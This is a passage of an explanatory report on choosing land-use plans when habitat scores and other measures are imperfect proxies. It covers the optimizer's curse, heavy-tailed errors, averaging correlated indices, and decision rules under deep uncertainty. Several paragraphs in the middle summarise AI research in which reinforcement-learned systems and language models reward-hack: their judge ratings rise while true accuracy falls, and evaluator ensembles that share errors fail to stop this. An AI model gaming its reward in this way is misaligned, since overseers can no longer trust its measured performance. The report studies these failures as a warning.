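Most of these systems are demonstrations. Young and colleagues call theirs a proof of concept, and its grid squares are up to about 28 kilometres across, much too coarse for an estate. Governments do sometimes use such tools. An earlier system of the same type led to a competition during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Young and colleagues report that officials in Spain and Iceland used some of its results. Gall and colleagues say nobody should use their maps to prescribe what happens in a particular place. Yao tested a single stretch of lakeshore and offers the planner as a way to compare scenarios.

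The Canadian study is the most closely tied to policy. Sustainability in the Digital Age presents it as the scientific foundation for a national strategy, which commits $3.8 billion to conservation and names AI as one of its main tools, but gives no example of the government using the planner to choose a reserve.

Even a perfect score in simulation wouldn't show whether a habitat score or a species index is valid, which is the land company's main question. CAPTAIN's simulator can count exactly how many species survive, so the reward can be the real goal, but on an estate the company can reward only a proxy. The simulations therefore test how well an agent pursues a goal that the computer can measure without error.

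They also depend on assumptions about how people and wildlife behave. In CAPTAIN, protection takes effect immediately and never lapses, whereas many real reserves lack the staff to enforce their rules. If the simulated species recover too easily, every policy that protects them will look better than it should.

Failures in simulation are more informative than successes. When an agent maximised area, species did no better than under random protection, even though every simulated reserve worked perfectly, and weaker enforcement would be unlikely to improve that result. To test whether a successful planner also works outside the simulator, someone could protect a random half of the sites it recommends first and survey both halves for several years.

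## Representing doubt about what a measure captures

A planning program stores a field's habitat score as a single number, such as 12 units per hectare, with no record of how reliably that number indicates wildlife. If the land company wants the optimiser to allow for doubt about the score, it has to identify what kind of doubt it has and build that into the calculation.

### Four uncertainties and a disagreement

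The company should record four kinds of uncertainty separately, because different work reduces each one:

| Uncertainty | Example on the estate | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Surveyors visited only some fields and missed some birds | More sites and more visits |
| Unknown model parameters | Nobody knows what share of lapwing chicks survive in a typical year | Studies of lapwing survival |
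| Chance in future events | A wet spring may flood the nests | Nothing, although the company can estimate how often it happens |
| Doubt about validity | A field with a high habitat score may have few insects | Comparing the score with insect surveys |

In *Calibration, Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analysis of Complex Ecological Models*, Malchow and Hartig (2026) distinguish uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge, which research can reduce, from uncertainty due to chance. One number can involve both. *Eight quick tips for data-model integration in ecology* gives the example of average clutch size (the average number of eggs in a nest), which may vary because people miscount or because birds differ by chance. Better counting removes the mistakes but not the differences between birds.

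Doubt about validity is easy to overlook, because even perfect predictions of a field's future habitat score wouldn't establish whether the score tracks insects. If the company reports a single ±10% margin of error, readers can't tell whether it covers that doubt.

*This Is What We Don't Know* counts expert disagreement among the sources of uncertainty in a risk assessment. Disagreement over values needs separate treatment, because no survey can settle it. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* lists differences in values among analysts separately in its typology. Two trustees of the estate may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether bees matter more than skylarks. If the software records this as a 60% chance that bees matter more, it treats one trustee as probably mistaken and may produce a compromise that neither wants. The company can instead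 store a set of weights for each trustee's view and run the search under each.

Some apparent uncertainty comes from vague words. *Identifying, reducing, and communicating uncertainty in community science* uses a scheme that separates this linguistic uncertainty from gaps in knowledge. For example, people who can't agree whether a lightly grazed field is "wild" need to define the word, because surveying the field won't settle their disagreement.

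### Why the winning plan disappoints

Suppose the true benefits of the available plans follow a standard normal distribution, so the average is 0 and about two-thirds fall between −1 and 1. Each plan's score is its benefit plus an independent error with the same spread. The correlation between score and benefit is then 0.71, which would be excellent in a field survey.

If an optimiser picks the highest-scoring of 100 plans, the winning score averages about 3.5. This is the standard deviation of the scores (√2, or about 1.41) multiplied by 2.51, the average highest value in 100 draws from a standard normal distribution. Because benefit and error vary equally, each makes up half of any score on average, so the winning plan's benefit averages about 1.8. With 10,000 plans, the winning score averages about 5.4 and the benefit about 2.7.

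The larger search still finds a better plan, but the score overstates the benefit by 2.7 instead of 1.8. Manheim compares this with height and basketball. Tall people tend to be better players, but the best few players among the very tallest people are unlikely to be the tallest of that group.

Even a short list of options has this problem, known as the optimizer's curse. *Correction to* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which corrects their earlier paper on the curse, reports that when three options are equally good, the winning estimate overstates the true value by 0.85 standard errors on average. If the options' true values are one standard error apart, the average overstatement is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error. At three standard errors apart, the overstatement is only 0.07, because the best option usually has the highest estimate.

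The standard remedy is to shrink each score towards the average, and to shrink unreliable scores more. In the example of 100 plans, that means halving every score, which doesn't change the ranking but gives the company a realistic figure to compare with profit. If some scores are more reliable than others, shrinking can change the ranking. Suppose plan A scores 3 with the usual error, while plan B scores 2 with an error half that size. The expected benefit is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for A and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 for B, so B is the better choice.

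*Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction depends on what the decision-maker wants. A company that wants an honest forecast for its chosen plan may need a different correction from one that wants to minimise its losses from choosing the wrong plan.

### When the error has heavy tails

In the example, searching more plans always helps, because normally distributed errors are hardly ever enormous. An error has heavy tails if huge values are rare but still far more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose one plan in 1,000 also has a data fault that adds anything from ten to many thousands to its score.

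| Plans searched | Average benefit of the winner, normal errors only | With rare, huge faults |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | About 0 |

A set of 100 plans usually contains no faults, but a set of 10,000 contains about ten. In the larger set, the plan with the largest fault wins regardless of its benefit, so the company would do as well by picking a plan at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. If the error is independent of the benefit and has much heavier tails, the plans that pass a very high score threshold are, on average, no better than plans in general. If the error's tails are light enough and the benefit has no upper limit, raising the threshold raises the average benefit of the plans that pass without limit. They accept that errors are probably not independent of benefits in practice, so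 the theorem shows a risk of relying on extreme scores but does not predict what would happen on a given estate.

Capping the score stops one enormous error from deciding the result, but smaller errors below the cap can still put plans in the wrong order. Mean species abundance can never exceed 1, whereas new arrivals pushed the uncapped intactness index to 231 at one site.

### Estimating validity from field surveys

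On a real estate nobody knows how large the error is, but the company can estimate it by fitting a line to its survey results:

species = *a* + *b* × score + residual

The slope *b* is the average difference in bird species for each extra unit per hectare. The residual is the part of a field's result that the score doesn't explain. In the example of 100 plans, a regression of benefit on score would give a slope of 0.5, and multiplying the winning score of 3.5 by this slope gives a benefit of about 1.8. A regression can therefore correct for selection, as long as the relationship also holds for the winning plans.

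Suppose the company surveys 22 fields with an average score of 10, a standard deviation of 5 and an average of 12 bird species. The slope is 0.4 and the residuals have a standard deviation, *s*, of 3 species. With 22 fields, the 95% range for the slope is 0.13 to 0.67. The standard error of a forecast for another field with score *x* is

*s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − mean score)² / *S*)

where *n* is the number of fields and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between their scores and the mean score. The 1 under the square root represents the new field's own residual. The other terms reflect uncertainty about the line, which grows for scores far from the mean.

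| Score per hectare | Predicted bird species | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.2 | 5 to 18 |
| 12 | 12.8 | 6 to 19 |
| 24 | 17.6 | 10 to 25 |

The field that scores 12 has only about a 65% chance of having more species than the field that scores 8. An optimiser that uses the score alone would always keep the field that scores 12, even if a small extra profit would be enough to justify building on it under the regression.

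 In plainer terms, the score alone gives the higher-scoring field an automatic preference, while the survey supports only a modest one.

The slope describes differences between existing fields. Raising a field's score from 8 to 12 may not bring in 1.6 more bird species, because something else, such as a history of light grazing, may account for both the higher scores and the extra species. Records from fields before and after management changed are better evidence of what raising the score would do.

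The forecast formula widens the range for unusual scores but not for unusual types of land. A newly created meadow with a score of 10 therefore gets the narrowest range, even if every surveyed meadow was old. The company can correct for this by surveying several types of land and measuring how much results differ between types at the same score. If those differences have a standard deviation of 4 species, the standard error for a new type of land rises from about 3.1 to √(3.1² + 4²), or about 5, and the 95% range widens from roughly ±6 species to at least ±10.

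Malchow and Hartig describe validation as testing predictions against independent data. The company can do this by leaving out one type of land, fitting the line to the rest and predicting the results for the type it left out. If the true results often fall outside the predicted ranges, the ranges are too narrow.

### Several indices from one habitat map

The company might hope to reduce the error by averaging five indices. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a formula for how many independent measures such an average is worth, if all the measures are equally accurate:

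effective number = *J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *J* is the number of measures and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Suppose the software calculates all five indices from the same habitat map. If the map wrongly shows an old meadow as recently sown grass, all five will undervalue it. With a correlation of 0.6, the five indices are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent ones. Adding more indices with the same correlation cannot raise this above 1/0.6, or about 1.7, so two indices with unrelated errors would be more informative than a hundred calculated from the same map.

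In the example of 100 plans, the plan chosen using one index has an average benefit of 1.8. Using the average of these five indices raises that to 1.9, whereas using the average of five indices with unrelated errors would raise it to 2.3.

Agreement among the indices is weak evidence that they are right. Afrin and Shihab prove that an error shared by all the measures can't be detected from the scores alone, because a different true benefit with a different shared error would produce the same scores. The company needs evidence from outside the map, such as a field survey.

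Surveys have errors too. If the company subtracts one mistaken survey result from all five indices, the mistake looks like an error the indices share. Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside checks with unrelated errors, ideally from different methods. For birds, the company could use observers on foot and automatic sound recorders. It would calculate the index's apparent error against each survey, then measure how far the two sets of errors vary together. The surveys' separate mistakes tend to cancel out, leaving the index's own error. However, when Afrin and Shihab used 80 pairs of results to set a guaranteed limit on the error, it was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a precise limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

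AI developers have tested averaging on reward models, which are neural networks that learn to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that averaging several reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the models made some of the same errors. Models that differed from the start of training worked better together than models that differed only in the final stage.

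Newer work also shows the limits of averaging several judges or reward models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models judged a system's answers to maths problems, and their average rating served as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the rating kept rising. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an average of *n* unbiased reward models approaches the best achievable result at a rate of 1/√*n*, but errors the models share remain however many models are averaged.

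*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes using uncertainty as a sign that the reward may be wrong. If the uncertainty comes from disagreement between models, discounting the reward can catch an error peculiar to one model but not an error they all share. On the estate, this method would lower the reward for a field on which the five indices disagree, but not for the misrecorded meadow.

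### Risk-averse training with nothing to avoid

Another approach is to train a planner to limit bad outcomes rather than improve the average. Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues (2026) tried this with CAPTAIN in *Beyond Expected Value*, using data on 583 species in New Zealand's seas. The planner chose 17,000 grid cells to protect. Each simulated run had a random level and pattern of disturbance, to represent events such as marine heatwaves. The risk-averse version learned only from the worst quarter of its runs.

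The team then tested each trained planner under ten different draws of the disturbance. Each planner ended with the same number of species in each extinction-risk category all ten times. The worst quarter of outcomes was therefore the same as the average, so aversion to bad outcomes could make no difference.

Quintero Ossa and colleagues give two reasons. Every run used the same climate scenario, and the disturbances were too mild to move any species into a different category. Categories are also a coarse measure of outcomes, so populations could have varied without changing the counts.

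They report that risk aversion did not improve results on any measure, but their table shows mixed results. The risk-averse planner left 20 species Near Threatened and 8 Vulnerable, compared with 28 and 10 for the comparable planner without risk aversion, but it also left 2 Endangered, while the other planner left none. These differences are not good evidence for or against risk aversion, because the team trained each planner only once and gave the risk-averse one twice as many runs per update.

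The team expects risk aversion to become useful with several climate scenarios and stronger disturbances. Risk aversion would then address chance in future events, but not doubt about the index. The species counts come from a model of habitat suitability. If that model wrongly assumes that a fish can live on muddy seabed, the same mistake affects the count in every simulated future. Similarly, the land company could simulate a thousand wet and dry years without learning whether its habitat score tracks beetles.

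To include doubt about validity, the company can add an outer loop to the simulation:

1. Draw one possible relationship between the score and wildlife from the range that the survey supports, including the extra allowance for unfamiliar land.
2. Keep that relationship fixed while simulating many years of weather.
3. Draw another relationship and repeat.

Each error drawn should apply to every field of the same type. Suppose a plan creates 40 new meadows, and the allowance for unfamiliar land is 4 species. If new meadows are worse for birds than the score implies, all 40 will probably be worse, so the average per meadow is uncertain by 4 species. If the program draws a separate error for each meadow, the errors mostly cancel out and the average appears uncertain by only 4/√40, or about 0.6 species. If all the meadows share the same error, the worst quarter of cases will include those in which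 the score is misleading, and a risk-averse planner can respond to them.

### Treating the objective as evidence

The methods so far start from a measure and estimate its error. Inverse reward design starts from the objective that someone wrote and asks what they probably wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written objective as evidence about the real one, and interpret it in light of the situations that its designer had in mind. They assume that

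P(written objective | real objective) ∝ exp(*β* × *V*)

where *V* is how good the system's behaviour in those situations would be, judged by the real objective, if it pursued the written one. A higher *β* means more confidence in the designer. The program then works backwards to find which real objectives are likely.

Suppose the company tests its objective on plans with houses, crops and woodland. The objective also includes a reservoir value copied from a table. No test plan had a reservoir, so the company would have been equally satisfied with any other value. The method therefore keeps a wide range of possible values for reservoirs and a narrower one for woodland.

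The planner still has to use that range. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the average over all the possible objectives ignores the uncertainty, because it gives the same answer as planning with the average objective. They instead judged each plan by its worst result across a sample of possible objectives, and chose the plan whose worst result was best. They tested this with a robot whose designer had written its objective using maps of dirt and grass, and which then encountered lava. A robot that followed the objective literally often drove across the lava. A robot that planned for the worst case usually avoided it, but did less well when a classifier had already mislabelled the ground.

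The method has limits that matter on an estate:

- It avoids everything unfamiliar, good or bad. A planner that distrusts reservoirs may also reject the first new wetland in the district.
- It needs a reference point. If the planner compares every plan with the estate's present state, it will leave the land alone unless a plan is better under every objective in the sample, even if the land is in poor condition.
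- The real objective, or something close to it, has to be among the possibilities. If no candidate objective includes beetles, the method can't discover that they matter.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the real objective is a weighted sum of known features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only a set of possible objectives whose probabilities the program can update.

People can also correct the objective after seeing what it produces. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method in which people compare the behaviour a written objective produces with behaviour from a trusted reference. The method then changes the objective only where it gave too much reward. On the estate, an ecologist could compare the optimiser's plan with an ordinary one and mark the fields whose scores are too high. The ecologist would catch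 errors visible on a plan, but not those that only a survey would reveal.

### Penalties for leaving familiar ground

A measure is most trustworthy on the kind of land where people have tested it, so a planner can include a penalty for plans that depart from that kind of land. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the real goal under some ordinary behaviour. In normal traffic, for example, journeys tend to be shorter when average speed is higher. In four realistic simulations, including traffic control and pandemic policy, the correlation broke down when a system optimised the proxy, and the real result was worse than under ordinary behaviour.

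Their penalty is larger when the correlation is weaker, and it grows quickly for options that are rare under ordinary behaviour. In land use, raising a habitat from 1% to 10% of an estate would add about 40 times as much to that habitat's part of the underlying distance measure as raising one from 40% to 49%. They prove that the real improvement is at least the proxy score minus the penalty, and in their tests the penalty led to better real results.

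Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and plan for the worst of all the objectives that have a given correlation with the proxy. Their formula can be applied to the earlier selection example, where the correlation is 0.71:

| Plans searched | Average benefit if errors are independent | Guaranteed average benefit for any errors with the same correlation |
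|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 12 | 1.15 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.77 | −2.86 |

The guarantee is best with three or four plans and disappears with more than 12. The large gain from searching 100 plans therefore depends on the assumption that the errors are independent and normal, which a correlation can't establish.

In five test environments, their planners had better worst-case results than the earlier penalty method. In the one test that included an average of several reward models, the average did only slightly better than ordinary behaviour. But planning for the worst case can be too cautious, and there is no principled way to choose the correlation. The team tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. The company could estimate the correlation from its survey, but with 22 fields,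 a measured correlation of 0.57 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

To reduce the excess caution, the team also tried limiting the possible objectives to weighted sums of known features. This helped when the list was right, but it helped less when the real objective included something missing from the list.

Kwa and colleagues prove that a common penalty for departing from familiar behaviour also fails when the measure's errors have heavy tails, because a system can earn an enormous score from a very rare action while hardly changing its behaviour overall. On an estate, this would be like a plan that is ordinary everywhere except for one field with an extremely high score.

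Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that a language model did more reward hacking later when its initial training was more cautious. The evidence is weak because they tested only three levels of caution, which would fall in that order by chance one time in six, and some of their measurements don't fit their explanation. Familiar land may also be in poor condition, and a planner that stays close to usual practice will rarely propose a wetland where people have drained fields for a century.

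### Whether the probabilities are invented

A sceptic may object that this replaces one doubtful number with several. Nobody has observed a "70% chance that the score is valid", and a made-up probability can look more scientific than admitting ignorance.

The objection is weaker where the company has survey data, because others can check the slope and its range. But even for a habitat that nobody has surveyed, using the score as it stands doesn't avoid the problem, since that amounts to giving one relationship between score and wildlife a probability of 100%.

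The company can represent its doubt even if it can't give a precise probability. Malchow and Hartig note that modellers may have a full probability distribution, a range or just a list of plausible values. If the company has only a list of plausible models, it can calculate the result under each one without saying how likely each is.

Suppose plan P improves two fields from 8 to 12 units per hectare, and plan Q improves one field of the same size from 12 to 24. Three models are consistent with what the company knows about how improvement affects birds:

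| Model | Species gained, plan P | Species gained, plan Q |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit adds 0.4 species | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Each unit adds 0.4 species up to a score of 12, then none | 3.2 | 0 |
| The score has no effect on birds | 0 | 0 |

The figures add up the gains in each field. Plan Q gains more habitat units, so an optimiser that maximised the score would choose it. The table shows that its advantage for birds depends on whether the number of species keeps rising once a field passes 12 units. The company can test this by surveying fields that landowners have improved beyond 12 units, without first agreeing on a probability for each model.

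Someone still has to choose which models to list, and leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. The company should therefore ask a critic of the score to add at least one model, and record who proposed each. Even then, the list can't include a problem that nobody has thought of. Manheim mentions robust decision-making, a family of methods for deep uncertainty and disputed values, but warns that it requires specialist analysis and managers who are closely involved. For a single estate, a short table like this one may be more useful, because the people who know the land can see which assumption changes the answer and say whether they believe it.

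## Choosing a plan when profit and disputed measures conflict

After the land company has worked out how far it trusts each measure, it still has to choose a plan. Suppose the optimiser has found three good ones. Plan A puts houses along the road, on the meadow and on a wet pasture, and creates the most new habitat to compensate. Plan B leaves the wet pasture alone. Plan C builds only along the road. All three meet the 10% rule.

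The table shows each plan's profit, then its profit plus the value of its effect on nature, in millions of pounds. That value depends on which of three readings of nature the company uses. All the estate's figures in this section are invented.

| | Profit alone | With habitat score | With invertebrates | With threatened species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Plan B | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
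| Plan C | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

Plan A adds £2 million of natural value to its profit when measured by the habitat score, but does £8 million of harm when measured by its effect on threatened species.

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* calls uncertainty deep when people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. The three readings may be rival answers to a factual question, such as which measure best predicts whether the estate's wildlife will survive, or they may reflect different views about which wildlife matters.

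### Five rules for the same table

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the habitat score | 12 | 9 | 6 | A |
| Highest average, with equal weights | 6 | 7.33 | 6.67 | B |
| Best worst case | 2 | 5 | 6 | C |
| Least regret | 5 | 3 | 6 | B |
| No measure may fall | Two fall | One falls | None fall | C |

A plan's regret is the difference in value between it and the best plan under the same reading. For example, plan B is worth 9 by the habitat score and the best plan is worth 12, so B's regret is 3. The least-regret rule chooses the plan whose largest regret across the readings is smallest.

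The rules lead to different plans from the same figures, so choosing a rule is part of choosing a plan. The company should choose the rule before anyone sees which plan it would select.

### Weights and who sets them

Trusting the habitat score means choosing plan A, which is simple and gives the best result if the score is right. But plan A is the worst of the three plans under either of the other readings.

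A weighted average uses all the readings. If the weights are well-founded probabilities, it also gives the best result on average. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) explains that, under standard assumptions about rational choice, a consistent decision-maker acts as if each scenario has a probability. Rules that avoid probabilities break at least one of those assumptions.

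Small changes in the weights can change which plan wins. Suppose the habitat score gets some weight and the other two readings share the rest equally. Plan C wins if the habitat score's weight is below about 14%, plan B wins from there to about 54%, and plan A wins above that. A consultant who enters 55% instead of 50% has therefore chosen plan A, which builds on the wet pasture. If the readings reflect different views about what matters, setting the weights is a political choice, and the trustees should make it.

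Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the result depends on which measures are on the list. If someone adds two indices calculated from the same habitat map, and each plan scores the same on them as on habitat, plan A's average rises to 8.4 and plan B's to 8, so plan A now wins.

People often don't need to agree on an exact weight. If one trustee would give the habitat score a weight of 20% and another would give it 50%, plan B ranks first for both.

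### Planning for the worst case

The worst-case rule needs no weights, and it suits a company that could not recover from a bad result. Under this rule the company would choose plan C, which is never worth less than 6. But the rule uses only each plan's lowest value, so the company would still choose C even if plan A were worth 100 by the habitat score.

The rule also depends heavily on the list of scenarios. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, points out that one scenario in which every option does badly can determine the choice, even if that scenario is unlikely and the options hardly differ in it. Suppose someone adds a severe drought in which plans A, B and C are worth £1.2 million, £1.1 million and £1.0 million. The rule switches from C to A, even though A is worth only £0.2 million more than C in that drought, which may never happen.

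The worst-case rule can also lead to paralysis, because if enough people add measures, every active plan will look terrible by at least one of them. Suppose the company adds the option of leaving the estate alone, worth 2 under every reading, and a critic adds a reading based on grassland fungi, in which plan A is worth 0 and plans B and C are worth 1. Under the worst-case rule, the company would now do nothing, although plan B averages 5.75 across the four readings.

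Doing nothing may look safe only because nobody has examined it as closely as the other plans. Bennett et al. (2018) stress that every decision carries risk, including the decision to monitor. If the meadow is slowly turning into scrub, the figures for leaving it alone should include that loss.

In *Conservation planning under uncertainty in urban development and vegetation dynamics*, Troupin and Carmel (2018) tested what happens when planners prepare for a single bad future. They designed reserves of equal total area for 48 bird species in Israel, using 12 scenarios for the next 60 years. Under severe climate change, reserves designed for that future and reserves designed using every scenario both met the targets for about 36 species. But if climate change was moderate, the reserves designed for the severe case met the targets for an average of 26.5 species, compared with 30.2 for those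 designed using every scenario.

This is evidence against planning for only one scenario, but it doesn't directly test the worst-case rule, which compares plans across all the scenarios. The differences were also modest, partly because most of the good habitat was in the same few places in every scenario.

Anderson and Zachary describe a compromise, which is to plan for the worst probabilities within an agreed range. If each of the three original readings must have a probability of at least 25%, plan B's lowest possible average is 6.75, compared with 6.5 for C and 5 for A, so B is the best choice. If the minimum probability is only 10%, C is the best choice.

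### Least regret and the plans nobody chooses

Planners like the least-regret rule because they can follow a clear procedure without having to defend any probabilities. Zachary describes its use in deciding how much electricity capacity Great Britain should buy. The drought doesn't affect which plan the rule chooses, because the plans differ by at most £0.2 million in the drought.

Anderson and Zachary compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, where every cost was between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under least regret. Least regret came close to the best possible result of 0.325, which comes from choosing the option with the lowest average cost.

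The rule's main weakness is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose a director who prefers plan A proposes a plan D, worth 15 by the habitat score, 2 by invertebrates and 0 by threatened species. Plan D's largest regret is 7, so the rule rejects it. But D raises the best result by the habitat score from 12 to 15, which increases plan B's largest regret from 3 to 6. Plan A's largest regret is still 5, so the rule now selects A instead of B. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for a project could exploit this.

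An optimiser can cause the same problem without anyone intending it. Regret is the gap between a plan's score and the highest score, and the highest-scoring plan is the most likely to exploit a flaw in the measure. An absurd plan with a huge habitat score could therefore give a sensible plan a high regret. An ecologist should remove unrealistic plans before the company calculates regret.

Both rules can also depend on very few scenarios. Zachary shows that when the company is choosing a single amount, such as the number of hectares to leave wild, two extreme scenarios determine the answer under common conditions. Planners who use these rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities may therefore end up choosing the extreme scenarios arbitrarily.

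### Forbidding a fall in any measure

A rule that no measure may fall is easy to explain and needs no weights. On the estate, it allows only plan C, which earns £2 million less than B and £4 million less than A.

Each extra measure can only shorten the list of permitted plans. Measurement errors shorten it further. If a harmless plan has an independent 20% chance of wrongly showing a fall on each of ten measures, it has only an 11% chance of passing them all.

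In *robust.prioritizr*, Cho and Hanson measured the cost of strict requirements in Victoria, Australia. Their program looks for the cheapest reserves that protect enough of each species' habitat under several climate scenarios and dates. The table compares four standards, using the example of the orange-bellied parrot, which had a habitat target of 15,270 square kilometres.

| When the reserves must meet the targets | Extra cost | Parrot habitat protected by 2090 with high emissions |
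|---|---|---|
| Historical conditions only | – | 5,021 km² |
| At least 75% of cases | 22% | 7,357 km² |
| On average across the worst quarter of cases | 59% | 10,753 km² |
| Every case | 83% | Target met |

The cost is itself a proxy, based on an index of human pressure on the land. The strictest standard can also be impossible to meet if a species has no suitable habitat left in one scenario, so Cho and Hanson lowered some targets to what was achievable.

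The 75% standard is much cheaper, but it limits only how often the reserves fail, not how badly. On the estate, a similar rule might require that at least two of the three measures don't fall. That would permit plan B, but also a plan that wiped out every threatened species while the other two measures held steady.

### What a survey is worth

If the readings are rival answers to a factual question, the company may be able to find out which is right before it chooses. It would then pick plan A, B or C and get £12 million, £8 million or £7 million respectively. If the readings are equally likely, that averages £9 million, compared with £7.33 million for choosing plan B now. A survey that settled the question would therefore be worth up to £1.67 million, though part of that is value to nature rather than profit for the company.

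Real surveys are less reliable. If the survey identified the right reading 80% of the time, with its mistakes split equally between the other two, it would be worth about £0.97 million. An error-free survey that showed only whether the habitat score was right would be worth £1.33 million, so the company should test the score first.

Information is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. If the company were already 90% sure of the habitat score, even a perfect survey would be worth only £0.45 million. If plan B were best under every reading, the survey would be worth nothing, however uncertain the figures were. The survey also could not settle whether beetles matter more than lapwings.

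Results from studies of real conservation problems vary widely. *Quantifying the impact of uncertainty on threat management for biodiversity* (Nicol, Brazill-Boast and colleagues, 2019) used experts' estimates for 20 threats to 976 species and ecological communities in New South Wales. Managing a threat with current knowledge raised a species' chance of survival by 3.3 percentage points on average. Knowing in advance whether management would help raised the gain to 12.6 points. The value of information was highest for frequent fires and a plant disease, and lowest for invasive plants, because managers already knew that controlling them helped.

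These figures are upper limits, because they assume that research removes all the uncertainty. Nicol and colleagues also found almost no value in learning exactly how well managers could suppress a threat. They found more value in learning how species would respond, including what would happen to them if nobody intervened.

Holden, Akinlotan and colleagues (2024), in *Why shouldn't I collect more data?*, report that value-of-information studies often find that more data would not improve management much. *Value of information in natural resource management* warns against concluding from such results that monitoring is useless. The studies calculate the value of additional information to managers who already monitor, so a low value is no reason to stop monitoring.

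### Showing the trade-offs without a money value

The company can avoid many of these problems by not converting nature into money. A person choosing between the plans would then see something like this:

| | Today | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | – | £10 million | £8 million | £6 million |
| Habitat units above the legal minimum | – | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Invertebrate species in a standard survey | 60 | 30 (20 to 45) | 60 (50 to 70) | 65 (50 to 80) |
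| Breeding pairs of lapwings | 10 | 2 (0 to 4) | 7 (4 to 9) | 11 (8 to 14) |
| Can the company undo the damage? | – | No, if it drains the wet pasture | Mostly, over 20 years | Yes |

Choosing B over A costs £2 million in profit and keeps 30 more invertebrate species and five more pairs of lapwings. Choosing C over B costs another £2 million and keeps five more species and four more pairs.

This table also shows an assumption that trustees could have missed if they had debated the three readings using only the first table. That table counted plan A's loss of eight pairs of lapwings as £8 million of harm, which values each pair at £1 million. Even under the threatened-species reading, plan A is best if a pair is worth less than £400,000. Plan B is best between £400,000 and £500,000, and plan C is best above that.

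*Many objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem (2015)* similarly argues that a single formula for what people want often can't represent decision-makers who disagree. For a lake with an unknown pollution threshold, the study instead searches for plans that make different trade-offs, tests them again under deep uncertainty, and uses interactive charts to help people choose.

The retesting matters because a plan can work very well only in the future its designers expected. *Multiple uncertainties require a change of conservation practices for saproxylic beetles* examined forests that must provide both timber profits and dead wood for beetles. It found that plans that assumed a known future did much worse once the climate, storms and prices could vary. In *Robust Conservation Planning for Biodiversity Under Climate Change Uncertainty*, Rutschmann, Moskwik and colleagues (2025)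 tested five conservation strategies against hundreds of possible futures for each of 22 species to find where each strategy fails.

With hundreds of plans, a full table is too long to read. *Solving multi-objective optimization problems in conservation with the reference point method* (Dujardin and Chadès, 2018) describes a method in which the decision-maker sets a desired level for each objective and a program finds a plan that comes close. The decision-maker can then change the levels. If the trustees ask for £8 million and ten pairs of lapwings, none of the three plans meets both levels. The program can show that B is three pairs short and C is £2 million short, which is more useful than reporting that no solution exists.

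### Losses that nobody can reverse

If the company chooses plan C, it can switch to plan B or A later by building more houses, but once it has drained the wet pasture for plan A, it can't go back to plan C. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

Suppose a survey next year will show which reading is right, and that building in two stages adds £1 million to the cost. The averages before paying for the survey are:

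| First step | Habitat score is right | Invertebrates are right | Threatened species are right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build A now | 12 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Build B, then extend if justified | 11 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Build C, then extend if justified | 11 | 7 | 7 | 8.33 |

Plan B is the best choice at equal weights if the company can choose only once. If the company can learn and build more later, Plan C is the best first step. An optimiser that treats every plan as a single decision will miss this, so the company should let it evaluate plans built in stages.

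Waiting can be risky. If neglect is reducing the lapwings by 10% a year, ten pairs will fall to about seven during a three-year study. The company can keep managing the pasture for lapwings while it waits.

Some losses should not be accepted for any amount of profit, so they need a limit rather than a price. For the lapwing colony, the limit can't be zero risk, because lapwings may desert the estate under any plan. The company could reject any plan with more than a 5% chance of losing the colony, as estimated by the least favourable of its credible models.

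A limit for each project may still allow too much harm overall. If 20 independent projects each have a 5% chance of destroying a colony, there is a 64% chance that at least one colony is destroyed. A company with many sites, or a planning authority, therefore also needs a limit on total risk.

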